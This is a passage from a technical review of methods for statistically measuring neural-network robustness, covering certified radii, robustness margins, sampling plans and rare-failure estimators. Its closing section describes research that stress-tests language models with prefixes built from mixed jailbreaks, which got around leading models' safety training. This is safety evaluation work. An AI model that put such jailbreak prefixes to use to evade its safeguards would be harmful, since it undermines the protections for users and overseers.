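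They found no significant difference between training and test images for any of the 12 networks, and concluded that the training set is enough for analyzing a network's robustness. But with about 100 images of each kind, the test can miss a difference of nearly 20 points between two curves. The average radius was smaller on the test images for ten of the networks and equal, after rounding, for the other two. The same images were used for every network, so the first 100 test digits may just be slightly harder. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about new inputs has little reason to risk measuring training images instead.

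An evaluator also cannot reuse radii from another network, because an image that is easy to perturb for one network may be hard to perturb for another. The rank correlation between two networks' radii averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 would mean that both networks order the images identically.

#### After adversarial training

Adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary inputs, shifted the curves considerably. For the digit classifier with the highest median radius, training with PGD raised the average radius on test images from 0.073 to 0.290. It also changed the shape of the distribution. Most of the retrained digit classifiers no longer passed the test for a log-normal distribution, while one traffic-sign network passed it only after adversarial training. An evaluator therefore cannot assume a common shape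 for an unfamiliar network.

The digit classifier's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 78.2% after PGD training. The curves do not show this drop because they leave out misclassified images. At very small radii, the original network has higher robust accuracy than the PGD-trained one.

For larger problems, the verifier often could not locate the critical radius. On one CIFAR-10 network, it reached no verdict at any radius for 30% of test images with ordinary training and 62% after PGD training. Bosman and colleagues excluded that network from further analysis. For a PGD-trained traffic-sign network, timeouts or memory errors affected 85% of the images, and the average gap between the largest proven radius and the smallest one with a counterexample was 0.029. That gap is almost as large as the conventional radius an evaluator would want to check, 8/255 (0.031). The shape of the certified curve may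 therefore depend more on the verifier than on the network.

### The average certified radius

Researchers who study randomized smoothing often reduce the curve to one number, the average certified radius, which counts the radius of each misclassified input as zero. This metric is convenient for ranking methods because no one has to choose a threshold. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should abandon it.

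Their first argument concerns a classifier that always outputs the same class. Every noisy copy gets that class, so its certified radius grows without limit as the number of copies increases. Suppose there are two equally frequent classes and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The constant classifier is right on half the inputs. A second classifier is right on all of them, and under noise 90% of the copies of each input get the right class. Sun and colleagues calculate the averages with an error probability of 0.1% per certificate:

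| Noisy copies per input | Constant classifier | Classifier that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers reverses twice, although neither classifier changes. With more than 200 copies, the constant classifier always scores higher. With the usual 100,000 copies, it scores about 1.9, while the other cannot exceed 1.28. As with A and B, very large radii at half of the inputs raise the average enough to obscure the complete failure at the other half.

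The second argument is that a developer who wants a high average certified radius should concentrate on inputs that are already easy. In the smoothing formula given earlier, the certified radius rises steeply as p, the probability of the most frequent class under noise, approaches 1. With a standard deviation of 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. An input with p below one half adds nothing to the average, so a small improvement there has no effect.

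To test this, Sun and colleagues trained networks to do exactly that. After a warm-up period they discarded the hard training images, showed the network images with large radii more often, and searched for noise that would still cause errors on the easy ones. On CIFAR-10 this produced the highest average radius of all the methods they compared. The table gives certified accuracy for noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. CAT-RS had the best average among the earlier methods:

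| Training method | Average radius | ε = 0 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Focus on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

Training with random noise alone gives by far the lowest average radius but the highest certified accuracy at ε = 0 and 0.25. The other two methods are clearly better from 0.5 upwards. Sun and colleagues accept that this is real progress at large radii, but object that the average hides the lower accuracy at small ones. Of 13 papers they surveyed, ten used customized networks and claimed the best results. Seven of those ten based the claim on the average radius without improving accuracy at every radius.

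The average certified radius also gives only a weak lower bound on the share of inputs certified at a given radius. With 100,000 noisy copies of each input and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, no certified radius can exceed about 1.9. An average of 0.760 then implies a certified accuracy of at least (0.760 − 0.5)/(1.9 − 0.5) = 19% at ε = 0.5, while the measured figure was 49.6%. Without an upper limit on the radius, the average would guarantee nothing about this share, because a tiny fraction of inputs with very large radii could produce the same average.

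Even for one base network, the certified radii depend on the amount of noise and the formula used. For a given p, the radius grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the noise, but more noise also pushes more copies into other classes, which lowers p. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that the average radius rises with the noise until the standard deviation is between 0.5 and 1, then falls. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* compares the usual formula with one that also uses the probability of the second most frequent class. If the two leading classes have probabilities of 45% and 20% and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the usual formula certifies nothing, while the other gives a radius of about 0.18.

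Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii instead of the average, using the best noise level for each radius. When the number of noisy copies varies between studies, they suggest publishing the distribution of p over the inputs, estimated from many copies. If one network has a larger share of inputs than another above every value of p from 0.5 to 1, it is better regardless of the number of copies.

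Choosing the best noise level for each radius works for comparing training methods, but the resulting curve may not describe any single network. With random-noise training on CIFAR-10, the curve would start at 81.3% and still show 23.8% at ε = 1.0. The 81.3% comes from a network with a noise level of 0.25, which certifies nothing at ε = 1.0, and the 23.8% comes from a network with a noise level of 1.0, which classifies only 51.5% of unperturbed images correctly. A claim about a deployed network must be based on the curve for the noise level it will actually use.

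## Choosing the share of inputs that must be robust

An evaluator can also fix the share of inputs that must be robust and use the curve of robust share against radius to find the largest radius at which the network still reaches that share. For the one-feature classifier, the robust share at radius ε is 1 − 2ε. If 5% of inputs may fail, the largest radius is 0.025, and if only 1% may fail, it is 0.005.

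Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, named this radius and worked out how to estimate it. Let ε* be the critical radius of a random input that the network classifies correctly. The robustness margin for a tolerated proportion σ is the radius ε_σ with

P(ε* < ε_σ) = σ.

It is the σ-quantile of the critical radii. Kielhöfer and colleagues suggest σ = 5% as a common choice and a much lower value for tasks that tolerate fewer errors.

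They argue that σ is easier to choose than ε. Quality engineers routinely decide what proportion of defects is acceptable, whereas choosing a radius requires knowledge of both the application and verification. This helps when comparing networks, although their ranking can still change with σ. To approve a network, someone still has to find out whether perturbations in deployment stay below the margin.

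The margin also does not count misclassified inputs. One of the digit networks tested has an accuracy of 94.1%. If misclassified inputs counted as failures, more than 5% of inputs would fail before any perturbation, and no radius would meet σ = 5%.

### An interval from the sorted radii

Suppose an evaluator measures the critical radii of 100 random inputs and sorts them. Each radius has a 5% chance of lying below the true margin for σ = 5%, so the number below it is binomial with a mean of 5. There is a 95.1% probability that this number is between 2 and 10, inclusive. In that case, the 2nd smallest radius is below the margin and the 11th smallest is not, so the margin lies between them. This requires no assumption about the shape of the curve.

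The 2nd smallest radius, at the lower end, is too high with a probability of 3.7%, and the 11th, at the upper end, is too low with a probability of 1.1%. An "at least" claim needs only the lower end, so the evaluator can claim with 96.3% confidence that at least 95% of inputs are robust at the 2nd smallest radius. This is the earlier counting test in another form, since only one of the 100 inputs fails at that radius and a 95% claim allows one failure among 93. The evaluator may take the radius from the data because σ and the rank were already fixed.

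For σ = 1%, 100 inputs are too few. The probability that all 100 radii lie above the true margin is 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%, so even the smallest radius is not a safe lower limit. A 95% interval with at most 2.5% error at the lower end requires 368 inputs. A 95% lower limit alone requires 299, the same number as in the zero-failure calculation above. At these sample sizes, the lower limit is the smallest radius in the sample, so a single timeout can pull it down.

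The formula that Kielhöfer and colleagues give does not reveal this problem. For 100 inputs and σ = 1%, it returns the interval from the smallest to the 4th smallest radius, which contains the true margin only 62% of the time. The same problem occurs for σ = 5% with fewer than 72 inputs.

### Estimating the margin from a log-normal curve

The second estimator assumes that the critical radii follow a log-normal distribution, as Bosman and colleagues found plausible for most of their digit classifiers. The evaluator takes the logarithm of each radius and computes the mean m and standard deviation s of the results. If the assumption holds, the logarithm of the margin for σ = 5% lies 1.645 standard deviations below the true mean. Because m and s are themselves estimates, the interval has to be wider than a single point. Its limits come from the noncentral t distribution:

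ln(lower limit) = m − t₁₋α/₂ · s/√n, ln(upper limit) = m − tα/₂ · s/√n.

Here t₁₋α/₂ and tα/₂ are quantiles of that distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and a noncentrality of √n times 1.645. With 100 inputs, the 95% interval runs from about 2.0 to about 1.4 standard deviations below the mean. (The published formula omits the logarithm in the definitions of m and s, but the accompanying text makes clear that it belongs there.)

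Kielhöfer and colleagues tested both estimators on three networks that classify digits: net, net 256x4 and relu 4 1024. For each network they had the critical radii of up to 1,000 test images, excluding those it misclassified. They drew between 10 and 850 radii at random with replacement, computed both intervals, and repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size. They then counted how often the intervals of two networks did not overlap and were in the right order at σ = 5%. With the log-normal assumption, about 100 inputs were enough to identify the more robust network reliably. Without it, at least 200 were necessary. When two networks were equally robust, the assumption-free estimator often wrongly ranked one above the other with fewer than 20 inputs. This fits the calculation above, in which its nominal 95% interval contains the true margin only 63% of the time with 20 inputs.

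The figures of 100 and 200 depend on how far apart these particular networks are, and two closer networks would need more inputs. There are also reasons to trust the log-normal estimator less than the results suggest:

- The reference value was the assumption-free estimate from 850 radii, drawn from the same pool as the samples. The test therefore measures agreement with the pool, not with new images.
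- Kielhöfer and colleagues called an estimator accurate if the range spanned by nearly all of its 1,000 intervals included the reference value. An estimator can pass this test even if far fewer than 95% of its individual intervals contain that value.

*Robustness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Kielhöfer, 2024), an earlier thesis by the same first author, ranked the same three networks differently. Using about 1,000 test images for each network, it found net 256x4 the most robust, with an assumption-free 95% interval of 0.017 to 0.025, compared with 0.009 to 0.017 for net and 0.007 to 0.015 for relu 4 1024. The later paper found net 256x4 the least robust. The choice of images may explain the reversal, since the thesis used the first 1,000 test images and the later paper used the first 100 of each digit. Drawing repeatedly from one pool cannot reveal the uncertainty that comes from choosing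 that pool.

The thesis also called the log-normal assumption "too strong" and used a different, Bayesian estimator that needed only about 30 inputs. It ran this estimator 100 times per network. The resulting intervals overlapped the reference interval 95 times for net, 81 times for net 256x4 and 86 times for relu 4 1024. Overlap is a lenient criterion, yet two of the three networks fell well short of 95. But an estimate took only 30 to 62 hours on average, depending on the network, compared with 4,049 to 10,792 hours for the full set of images.

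Kielhöfer and colleagues recommend measuring more radii until the two networks' intervals no longer overlap, but this means stopping as soon as the data look decisive, which is one of the mistakes described earlier.

### Why the assumption matters most for a high required share

Inputs in the middle of the distribution largely determine m and s, but the margin depends on the weakest inputs, and a sample contains very few of those. Among 100 inputs, about five lie below the margin for σ = 5%, one below the margin for 1%, and usually none below the margin for 0.1%. As σ gets smaller, the result depends more on the assumed shape of the distribution and less on measurements.

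Suppose 1% of inputs are extremely fragile and the margins of the rest follow a log-normal curve. A sample of 100 inputs has a 37% chance of containing no fragile ones. In that case the curve fits the sample well, and the formula gives a large margin for σ = 0.5%, although the true margin is close to zero.

The smallest radius measured for a real digit classifier was 0.003, among 95 images. A log-normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation as its radii gives margins of 0.028 for σ = 5%, 0.020 for 1% and 0.014 for 0.1%. Even the lower end of the 95% interval for σ = 1% would be about 0.016, five times the smallest measured radius. Without the log-normal assumption, 95 images are too few to give any lower limit for σ = 1%. Bosman and colleagues also rejected the log-normal curve for net 256x4, one of the three networks in the margin tests. The assumption can save computing time in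 a rough comparison at σ = 5%, but a safety claim that at least 99% of inputs are robust should rest on counted inputs.

### From tolerated harm to a required share

A σ of 5% is a convention from hypothesis testing, and nothing about it reflects what a failure costs. A developer can derive σ from the number of failures that would be acceptable. Suppose a system receives a million inputs a day and 99.9% of them are locally robust. About 1,000 inputs a day are then unprotected, meaning that some perturbation within ε would change the class. Most of them never meet such a perturbation. If perturbations affect 100 inputs a day, chosen at random, the expected number of failures is at most

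100 × 0.001 = 0.1 a day,

or one every ten days. It is "at most" because a random perturbation of an unprotected input may leave the class unchanged.

To find the required share, the developer solves for σ:

σ = tolerated failures / perturbed inputs.

If one failure a year is acceptable and perturbations affect 100 inputs a day, σ is 1/36,500 and the required share is 99.997%. A zero-failure test of this share at 95% confidence needs about 109,000 inputs. Checking them would take a year and a half on one machine at the speed BaVerLy reached on the digit network described earlier. If only one failure in 50 causes harm, for instance because a second sensor catches the others, σ can be 50 times as large and about 2,200 inputs are enough. Adding such a safeguard may take less effort than proving a higher share, but the developer also needs evidence that no more than one failure in 50 would cause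 harm.

The calculation assumes that perturbations are no more likely to affect non-robust inputs than robust ones. Fog, for example, can violate this assumption because it disturbs images that are already hard to classify. If non-robust inputs are ten times as likely to be perturbed as the others, the expected number of failures rises from 0.1 to about 1 a day.

### Random and chosen inputs

An attacker who can recognize the unprotected inputs will perturb only those. With 1,000 of them a day to choose from, all 100 perturbed inputs can fail:

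| Robust share | Unprotected inputs a day | Failures if 100 random inputs are perturbed | Failures if an attacker chooses 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | up to 1 | up to 100 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | up to 0.1 | up to 100 |
| 99.99% | 100 | up to 0.01 | up to 100 |
| 99.999% | 10 | up to 0.001 | up to 10 |

Raising the required share from 99% to 99.99% makes random failures a hundred times rarer but leaves the attacker's maximum unchanged. The last row helps only if the attacker has to wait for inputs to arrive. An attacker who can submit inputs needs to find only one that is unprotected and can then use it repeatedly.

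Mangal and colleagues justify their probabilistic definition of robustness by observing that real inputs come from non-adversarial distributions. The share of robust inputs is the right measure when nobody selects inputs for their weakness and the harm grows with the number of failures. Sensor noise usually meets both conditions. If an attacker selects the inputs, or if a single failure would be a catastrophe, the weakest input the system could receive matters instead. No sample can establish that this input is robust, and when inputs are continuous, some always fail, as shown at the beginning. The developer then has to restrict what an attacker can submit, or certify each input when it arrives and pass uncertified ones to a person.

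Many attackers fall between these cases. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of attacker rules in a security context should give at least one sufficiently motivating example of where they apply. An example also helps in choosing the share of inputs that must be robust. Someone who puts stickers on road signs can choose the sign and the time of day but not the exact picture a passing car takes. If the attacker controls only the sign and time, the expected failure rate is at most the proportion of unprotected inputs in the worst group sharing a sign and time. That proportion is a better guide than the overall share, which is too optimistic, or the single weakest input, which is too pessimistic.

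### Networks close to the required share

A test on a finite sample of inputs will sometimes pass a network whose share of robust inputs is too low and fail one that meets the requirement. Manufacturers have the same problem when they inspect part of a shipment. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes such a test by two numbers, the sample size and the most defects the sample can contain for the shipment to pass. The test's operating characteristic curve shows the probability that a shipment passes for each true proportion of defects.

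To require that 95% of inputs be robust, an evaluator might check 100 inputs and pass the network if at least 95 receive a certificate. The table compares this rule with a stricter one that allows five failures among 208 inputs, taken from the earlier table of sample sizes. The true share here is the share of inputs that the verifier would certify.

| True share | Passes with at most 5 failures in 100 | Passes with at most 5 failures in 208 |
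|---|---|---|
| 92% | 18% | less than 0.1% |
| 94% | 44% | 1% |
| 95% | 62% | 5% |
| 97% | 92% | 41% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 98% |

The first rule wrongly passes a network with a share of 94% almost half the time. The second rarely does, but it fails a network with a share of 97%, which meets the requirement, 59% of the time. A developer who expects to be tested by the second rule should therefore aim for a share well above 95%.

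*Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* explains that the user of such a test chooses one quality limit that should nearly always pass, another that should nearly always fail, and a risk for each. The producer's risk is the chance of failing the first, and the consumer's risk is the chance of passing the second. A single required share supplies only the second limit. The distance between the limits largely determines how many inputs must be tested. With a consumer's risk of 5% at a share of 95%, 153 inputs are enough to pass a network that is robust on 99% of inputs at least nine times in ten. Passing a network that is robust on 97% of inputs at the same rate takes more than 800.

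The consumer's risk should be small when a wrongly approved network could injure someone. Wrongly rejecting a network mostly wastes time and money, so the developer can decide how many inputs are worth checking to avoid it.

### A minimum share for each group

As in the traffic-light example, an overall share can hide a weak group. If ten groups are equally common and the robust share is 99% in nine of them and 60% in the tenth, the overall share is 95.1%, which meets a requirement of 95%. The tenth group would fail if every group had to reach at least 90%.

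In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues looked for such differences in the same three digit-recognition networks. They measured the critical radii of 100 test images of each digit and found significant differences between digits in every network. One network could be more robust than another on one digit but less robust on a second, so a user cannot tell from the overall ranking which network is better for the digit that matters most. Accuracy also differed between digits. Relu 4 1024 recognizes 99.7% of ones but only 82.9% of eights, so if misclassified inputs count as failures, it cannot reach a minimum share of 90% for eights at any radius.

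They also measured how large a perturbation must be to turn a nine into a specific other digit, and this size often differed significantly between target digits. Their example of why this matters is a 130 km/h speed limit sign, which is far more dangerous to misread as a stop sign than as a 120 km/h sign. A developer could require 99.9% of inputs to be robust against the stop sign error and accept 95% for the 120 km/h error.

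Each additional minimum makes a network less likely to pass, whether or not it meets them all. If a network must pass a separate test at α = 5% in every group, one that falls short in any group has at most a 5% chance of passing overall, so the evaluator doesn't need to divide α among the groups. But suppose the minimum is 95% and the network's true share of robust inputs is 99% in each of ten groups. With 59 inputs per group and no failures allowed, it passes one group 55% of the time and all ten only 0.3% of the time. With 208 inputs per group and five failures allowed, it passes all ten about 83% of the time, but the evaluator must test 2,080 inputs instead of 590.

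If the evaluator publishes a separate lower limit for each of the ten groups and claims that all ten hold at once, they must divide α by ten. Claiming that at least 95% of a group's inputs are robust, after finding no failures in the sample, then requires 104 inputs per group instead of 59. For a rare group, the evaluator usually has to draw these inputs separately.

An average across groups is appropriate when failures do about as much harm in every group and the mix of groups in deployment is known. Minimum shares for each group are better when the mix is uncertain, when an attacker can choose the group, or when the harm would fall on particular people, such as pedestrians at night. A developer can also require both a high overall share and a somewhat lower minimum for each group.

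## Allowing some bad perturbations around each input

A network is not locally robust at an input if even one perturbation within ε changes the class. When perturbations arise at random, an evaluator may instead count an input as robust if at most a proportion t of the perturbations around it change the class. The limit t is called the local tolerance. The evaluator also has to decide how likely each perturbation is, and usually treats all perturbations within ε as equally likely.

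Li and colleagues combine t with σ, the tolerated proportion of inputs. For a random input x and a random perturbed version x′, their criterion is

P_x [ P_x′ ( class(f(x′)) ≠ class(f(x)) ) > t ] ≤ σ.

The inner probability is the failure rate around one input, and the outer probability is the share of inputs whose failure rate exceeds t. With t = 0, this is practically the same as counting locally robust inputs. If the scores vary continuously, other bad perturbations surround every clear counterexample, so any input with a clear counterexample has a failure rate above zero.

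The cumulative robustness function gives the share of inputs that pass at each value of t, and it never falls as t grows. For the one-feature classifier at ε = 0.1, an input at a distance d < 0.1 from the decision boundary has a failure rate of (0.1 − d)/0.2. The share that passes is then 80% at t = 0, 84% at t = 10% and 100% at t = 50%.

With many features, bad perturbations can be far rarer. Suppose a classifier adds up 784 pixel intensities and switches class when the sum rises by 392ε. Raising every pixel by ε/2 switches the class, so the critical radius is ε/2. But under random noise, the increases and decreases largely cancel, and the chance of such a rise is below one in 10¹⁰⁰. The input fails at t = 0 but passes at any other tolerance an evaluator is likely to choose.

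### Detecting very rare violations

For moderate tolerances, the evaluator can sample perturbations and count failures. The zero-failure formula applies with t in place of σ. At 95% confidence, the evaluator needs 299 random perturbations without a failure to show that the failure rate at one input is at most 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is at most 0.1%. An input whose failure rate exceeds the tolerance has up to a 5% chance of passing this test, but that weakens the claim about the population only slightly. If 59 random inputs all pass, the evaluator can claim that at least 94.8% of inputs meet the tolerance, instead of 95%.

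For t = 10⁻¹⁰, the same test needs about 30 billion perturbations per input. With 100,000 perturbations, the chance of seeing even one failure at that rate is one in 100,000. Li and colleagues therefore estimate the failure rate from the margin, which is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the original class. A positive margin means that the class has changed. Their procedure, ACE, has five steps:

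1. Draw random inputs, and 200 random perturbations of each. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the margins around every input.
2. Fit a normal distribution to the margins and calculate how much of it lies above zero. For small ε, the change in the margin is roughly a weighted sum of many independent pixel changes, which tends towards a normal distribution.
3. For some of the inputs, estimate the failure rate more carefully with adaptive multilevel splitting. This method keeps the 10% of perturbed copies with the highest margins, multiplies them, moves them at random without letting their margins fall back, and repeats. Each round reaches events about ten times as rare, so ten rounds reach a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰.
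4. Fit a straight line that relates the logarithms of the careful estimates to those of the normal estimates, and use it to correct the estimates for the remaining inputs.
5. For each t, calculate the share of inputs with a failure rate of at most t.

They tested this on a network that recognizes handwritten characters, giving each method about two hours:

| Method | Inputs | t = 10⁻⁵ | t = 10⁻¹⁰ | t = 10⁻¹⁵ |
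|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting failures among 100,000 perturbations | 25 | 96.7% | no estimate | no estimate |
| Splitting at every input | 70 | 94.9% | 87.6% | 76.4% |
| ACE, with splitting at 60 inputs | 800 | 95.0% | 86.4% | 73.5% |

With a required share of 90%, the network passes at t = 10⁻⁵ and fails at t = 10⁻¹⁰, so a report has to state t along with the share.

ACE gave more repeatable results than splitting alone, with a standard deviation at t = 10⁻⁵ of 0.4 points instead of 2.7 over 30 repetitions. But repetition does not reveal an error that every run shares, such as one caused by assuming a straight-line relationship that doesn't hold. Li and colleagues could check their predictions only against the splitting estimates, because computing the true failure rates would have taken too long. For most of the 800 inputs, the result is therefore a statistical prediction rather than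 a certificate.

### RoMA and gRoMA

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, also extrapolate from a fitted distribution, but they fit it to the scores of the wrong classes. They count a perturbation as a failure only if a wrong class gets a score of at least 60%, on the grounds that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when the score is lower. For each input, RoMA works as follows:

1. Draw random perturbations within ε. The main experiments use 1,000 per input.
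2. Run the network on each and record the highest score of any wrong class.
3. Apply the Anderson–Darling test, which checks whether a sample is compatible with a normal distribution and gives extra weight to the tails.
4. If the scores fail the test, apply the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each score s with (s^λ − 1)/λ for a suitable λ, and test again. If they still fail, stop without a result.
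5. Calculate how much of the fitted distribution lies above the 60% threshold. This is the estimated failure rate, and RoMA reports one minus this rate as the robustness score.

In one example, the recorded scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a failure rate of about 4% and a robustness score of 96%. But any wrong class that scores above 0.5 wins, because the scores of all classes sum to 1, and under the fitted curve this happens for about 49% of perturbations. An evaluator who counts every change of class would fail this input at any t below 49%.

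Levy and Katz ran RoMA on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with ε = 0.04 in ℓ∞ distance, which took 37 minutes. The average estimated failure rate ranged from 0.61% for trucks to 2.89% for cats. With about 1,000 images per class, random variation in which images were drawn cannot explain this gap. However, RoMA returned no result for 9.5% of the images, so the averages exclude them. Under the rule that undecided inputs count as failures, these images could change the ranking of the classes.

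The scores were normally distributed for fewer than 13% of the images before the transformation. Levy and Katz argue that the Anderson–Darling test ensures that the results are sound, but passing it means only that the test found no clear deviation from normality in the sample. They mention an aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour. In a normal distribution, an event that rare lies six standard deviations from the mean, while the largest of 1,000 values typically lies just over three away. Any estimate beyond that point depends on the assumption of normality. For tolerances of 0.3% or more, the evaluator doesn't need this assumption, because 1,000 perturbations are enough for a zero-failure test.

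gRoMA, which the section on choosing inputs described, averages RoMA's results over about 100 images of one class. By its definition, a failure is a change of 0.07 or more in the score of that class. A drop from 0.95 to 0.85 is a failure even if the class stays the same, but a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 is not, even if the class changes.

To bound the error of the average, Levy and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent values that always lie within a range of width w, it states

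P(|sample average − true average| ≥ e) ≤ 2 exp(−2ne²/w²).

They set the range to five standard deviations of the measured scores on either side of the mean. For an error of e = 5 percentage points, they obtained a probability below 0.16% for ships and below 0.0005% for airplanes. But the inequality requires a range that contains every possible score, and robustness scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With w = 1 and n = 100, the bound exceeds 1, so it provides no guarantee. Guaranteeing an error of at most 5 points with 95% confidence would take 738 images.

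The difference matters when a few inputs are much worse than the rest. If 6% of airplane images failed under every perturbation, a random sample of 100 would miss them all 0.2% of the time, and the average would then be off by about six points. That is about 400 times as often as the stated 0.0005%. The bound also leaves out errors in RoMA's estimate for each image, and it assumes that the images represent the class.

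### What an average failure rate guarantees

Suppose the average failure rate over all inputs is 0.1%. This figure is compatible with very different networks:

| Distribution of failures | Locally robust inputs | Pass at t = 0.5% | Pass at t = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input fails on 0.1% of perturbations | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% of inputs fail on 1% of perturbations | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.1% of inputs fail on all perturbations | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

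The robust share can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 99.9%. It cannot be higher, because no input has a failure rate above 100%. The harm can also differ. If the inputs are people's faces, the first network occasionally fails on perturbed images of each person, while the last always fails on perturbed images of one person in a thousand.

Markov's inequality gives the guarantee that an average does support. The share of inputs with a failure rate of t or more is at most the average divided by t. For an average of 0.1%:

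- at least 90% of inputs have a failure rate below 1%;
- at least 99% have a failure rate below 10%;
- for t = 0.1% or less, the inequality guarantees nothing.

The first of these limits cannot be tightened, because exactly 10% of inputs to the second network in the table have a failure rate of 1%. To guarantee that a share 1−σ of inputs have a failure rate of at most t, the average failure rate must be at most σ × t. For example, guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 0.1% for 99% of inputs requires an average of at most 0.001%.

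RoMA's results suggest that failures are unevenly distributed in practice. For cat images, the average failure rate was 2.9% and the standard deviation between images was 8.8 points, so many images must be well below the average and some far above it. From the average alone, Markov's inequality guarantees only that at most 29% of the cat images with a result have an estimated failure rate of 10% or more. An evaluator who has the rate for each image can count how many reach 10%.

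The count of locally robust inputs also limits the average failure rate. If at least 99% of inputs have a failure rate of at most 0.1%, the average is at most 0.99 × 0.1% + 1% ≈ 1.1%, even if the remaining inputs always fail.

### Random noise or an attacker

Whether a small t is acceptable depends on where perturbations come from. Levy and Katz compare a network to a jet engine, which regulators approve despite occasional failures because the manufacturer knows how often they occur. They argue that widely deployed systems, such as those in aerospace, will encounter scratched lenses and disrupted communications more often than inputs designed by an attacker. A safety analysis of accidental perturbations needs the failure rate.

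An attacker who can calculate a bad perturbation can use it however rare it is. In the 784-pixel example, random noise would almost never produce the change that an attacker makes by brightening every pixel a little. An attacker limited to random attempts can still succeed by making enough of them. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, 100,000 attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so t must be much smaller than one divided by the number of attempts to make success unlikely. Li and colleagues justify their tolerance by citing defenses that add noise to the input, which can weaken attacks when bad perturbations are rare. This justification applies only to systems that use such a defense.

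The result also depends on the assumed noise, even without an attacker. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators rarely know the real distribution of perturbations, so they search for one within the permitted radius that causes many errors. A small network takes features of the image and its true label, and outputs a mixture of seven normal distributions. The method draws noise from this mixture, enlarges it to the size of the image and limits it to the radius. Training adjusts the mixture to make wrong classes more likely. The method then measures how often the classifier still picks the right class on new test images with this noise.

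They compared the result with fixed noise and with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. These figures are for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255 and include only images that the network classified correctly without noise:

| Network | Uniform noise | Normal noise | Learned noise | Not broken by AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 97.21% | 95.28% | 76.29% | 0.00% |
| ResNet50 | 94.94% | 92.42% | 86.84% | 0.00% |
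| VGG16 | 93.36% | 89.08% | 74.53% | 0.00% |
| WideResNet50 | 96.25% | 94.20% | 81.32% | 0.01% |

The noise columns give the average probability of keeping the right class, and the last column counts images. ResNet18 is the best of the four under uniform noise but the second worst under learned noise. A developer who chose it for its 97% under uniform noise would have relied on an assumption about noise that may not hold. The last column shows that practically none of these images is locally robust at this radius, regardless of the noise figures.

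Wang and colleagues describe their figure as a conservative estimate. They prove that the lowest probability over all permitted distributions is at least the locally robust share and at most the probability under any one of those distributions. If the permitted distributions include noise that always makes the worst change to a given image, the lowest probability equals the locally robust share. The evaluator therefore still has to decide which distributions are realistic.

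The training may also miss the worst permitted distribution, and the estimate then overstates the network's robustness. Noise that can depend on both the image and its label should be at least as harmful as noise that can depend only on the label. For ResNet18, however, estimated robustness was higher under the more flexible noise (76.27%) than under the more restricted noise (64.88%), so the 76.27% is not a safe lower limit. When engineers can measure the real noise, sampling from those measurements is a better basis for a claim about random failures.

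### The same count for language models

For a language model, the neighborhood of an input can be a distribution of prompts. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, use such a distribution to measure whether responses differ because a prompt mentions a different demographic group. They start with a set of prompts that are identical except for the group, add the same randomly drawn prefix to the front of each, and collect the responses. The draw counts as unbiased only if a bias detector finds no disparity among the responses.

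The prefixes come from one of three distributions: random tokens, random mixtures of known jailbreaks (texts that get a model to ignore its safety training), or small random changes to a jailbreak's numerical representation inside the model. The number of unbiased results across repeated draws is binomial, so a Clopper–Pearson interval can bound the probability of an unbiased result. For example, if 45 of 50 random prefixes gave unbiased results, the 95% interval would run from 78.2% to 96.7%.

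This interval describes one set of prompts, just as a failure rate describes one image. To make a claim about many sets, the evaluator can draw sets at random and count those whose interval has a lower limit of at least 1−t. Averaging the probabilities across sets would again not show whether a few sets fail almost always or many fail occasionally.

Chaudhary and colleagues found that several prefixes, especially those based on jailbreaks, easily got around the safety training of leading models. Larger models were not consistently less biased. They state that their certificates describe average behavior under the chosen prefixes and do not cover the worst possible prefix.

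The certificates also depend on the detector. *Compared to What?* points out that evaluators using such tests tacitly attribute any difference between responses to the demographic group. A model that samples its responses can answer the same prompt in two different ways, so an evaluator should also run the detector on repeated responses to identical prompts. *Lumos* (2025) extends the approach to other properties, using written specifications from which a program can draw prompts. One specification draws a drug from a medical database, along with a disease the drug treats and a disease for which it is unsafe, and asks the model to identify the drug.

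Sampling can miss rare harmful responses, just as it can miss rare bad perturbations. According to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), sampling typically gives a lower bound of zero on the probability of harm, because the sample contains no harmful response. Its method steers generation towards harmful responses and still obtains a valid lower bound. Such a bound can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

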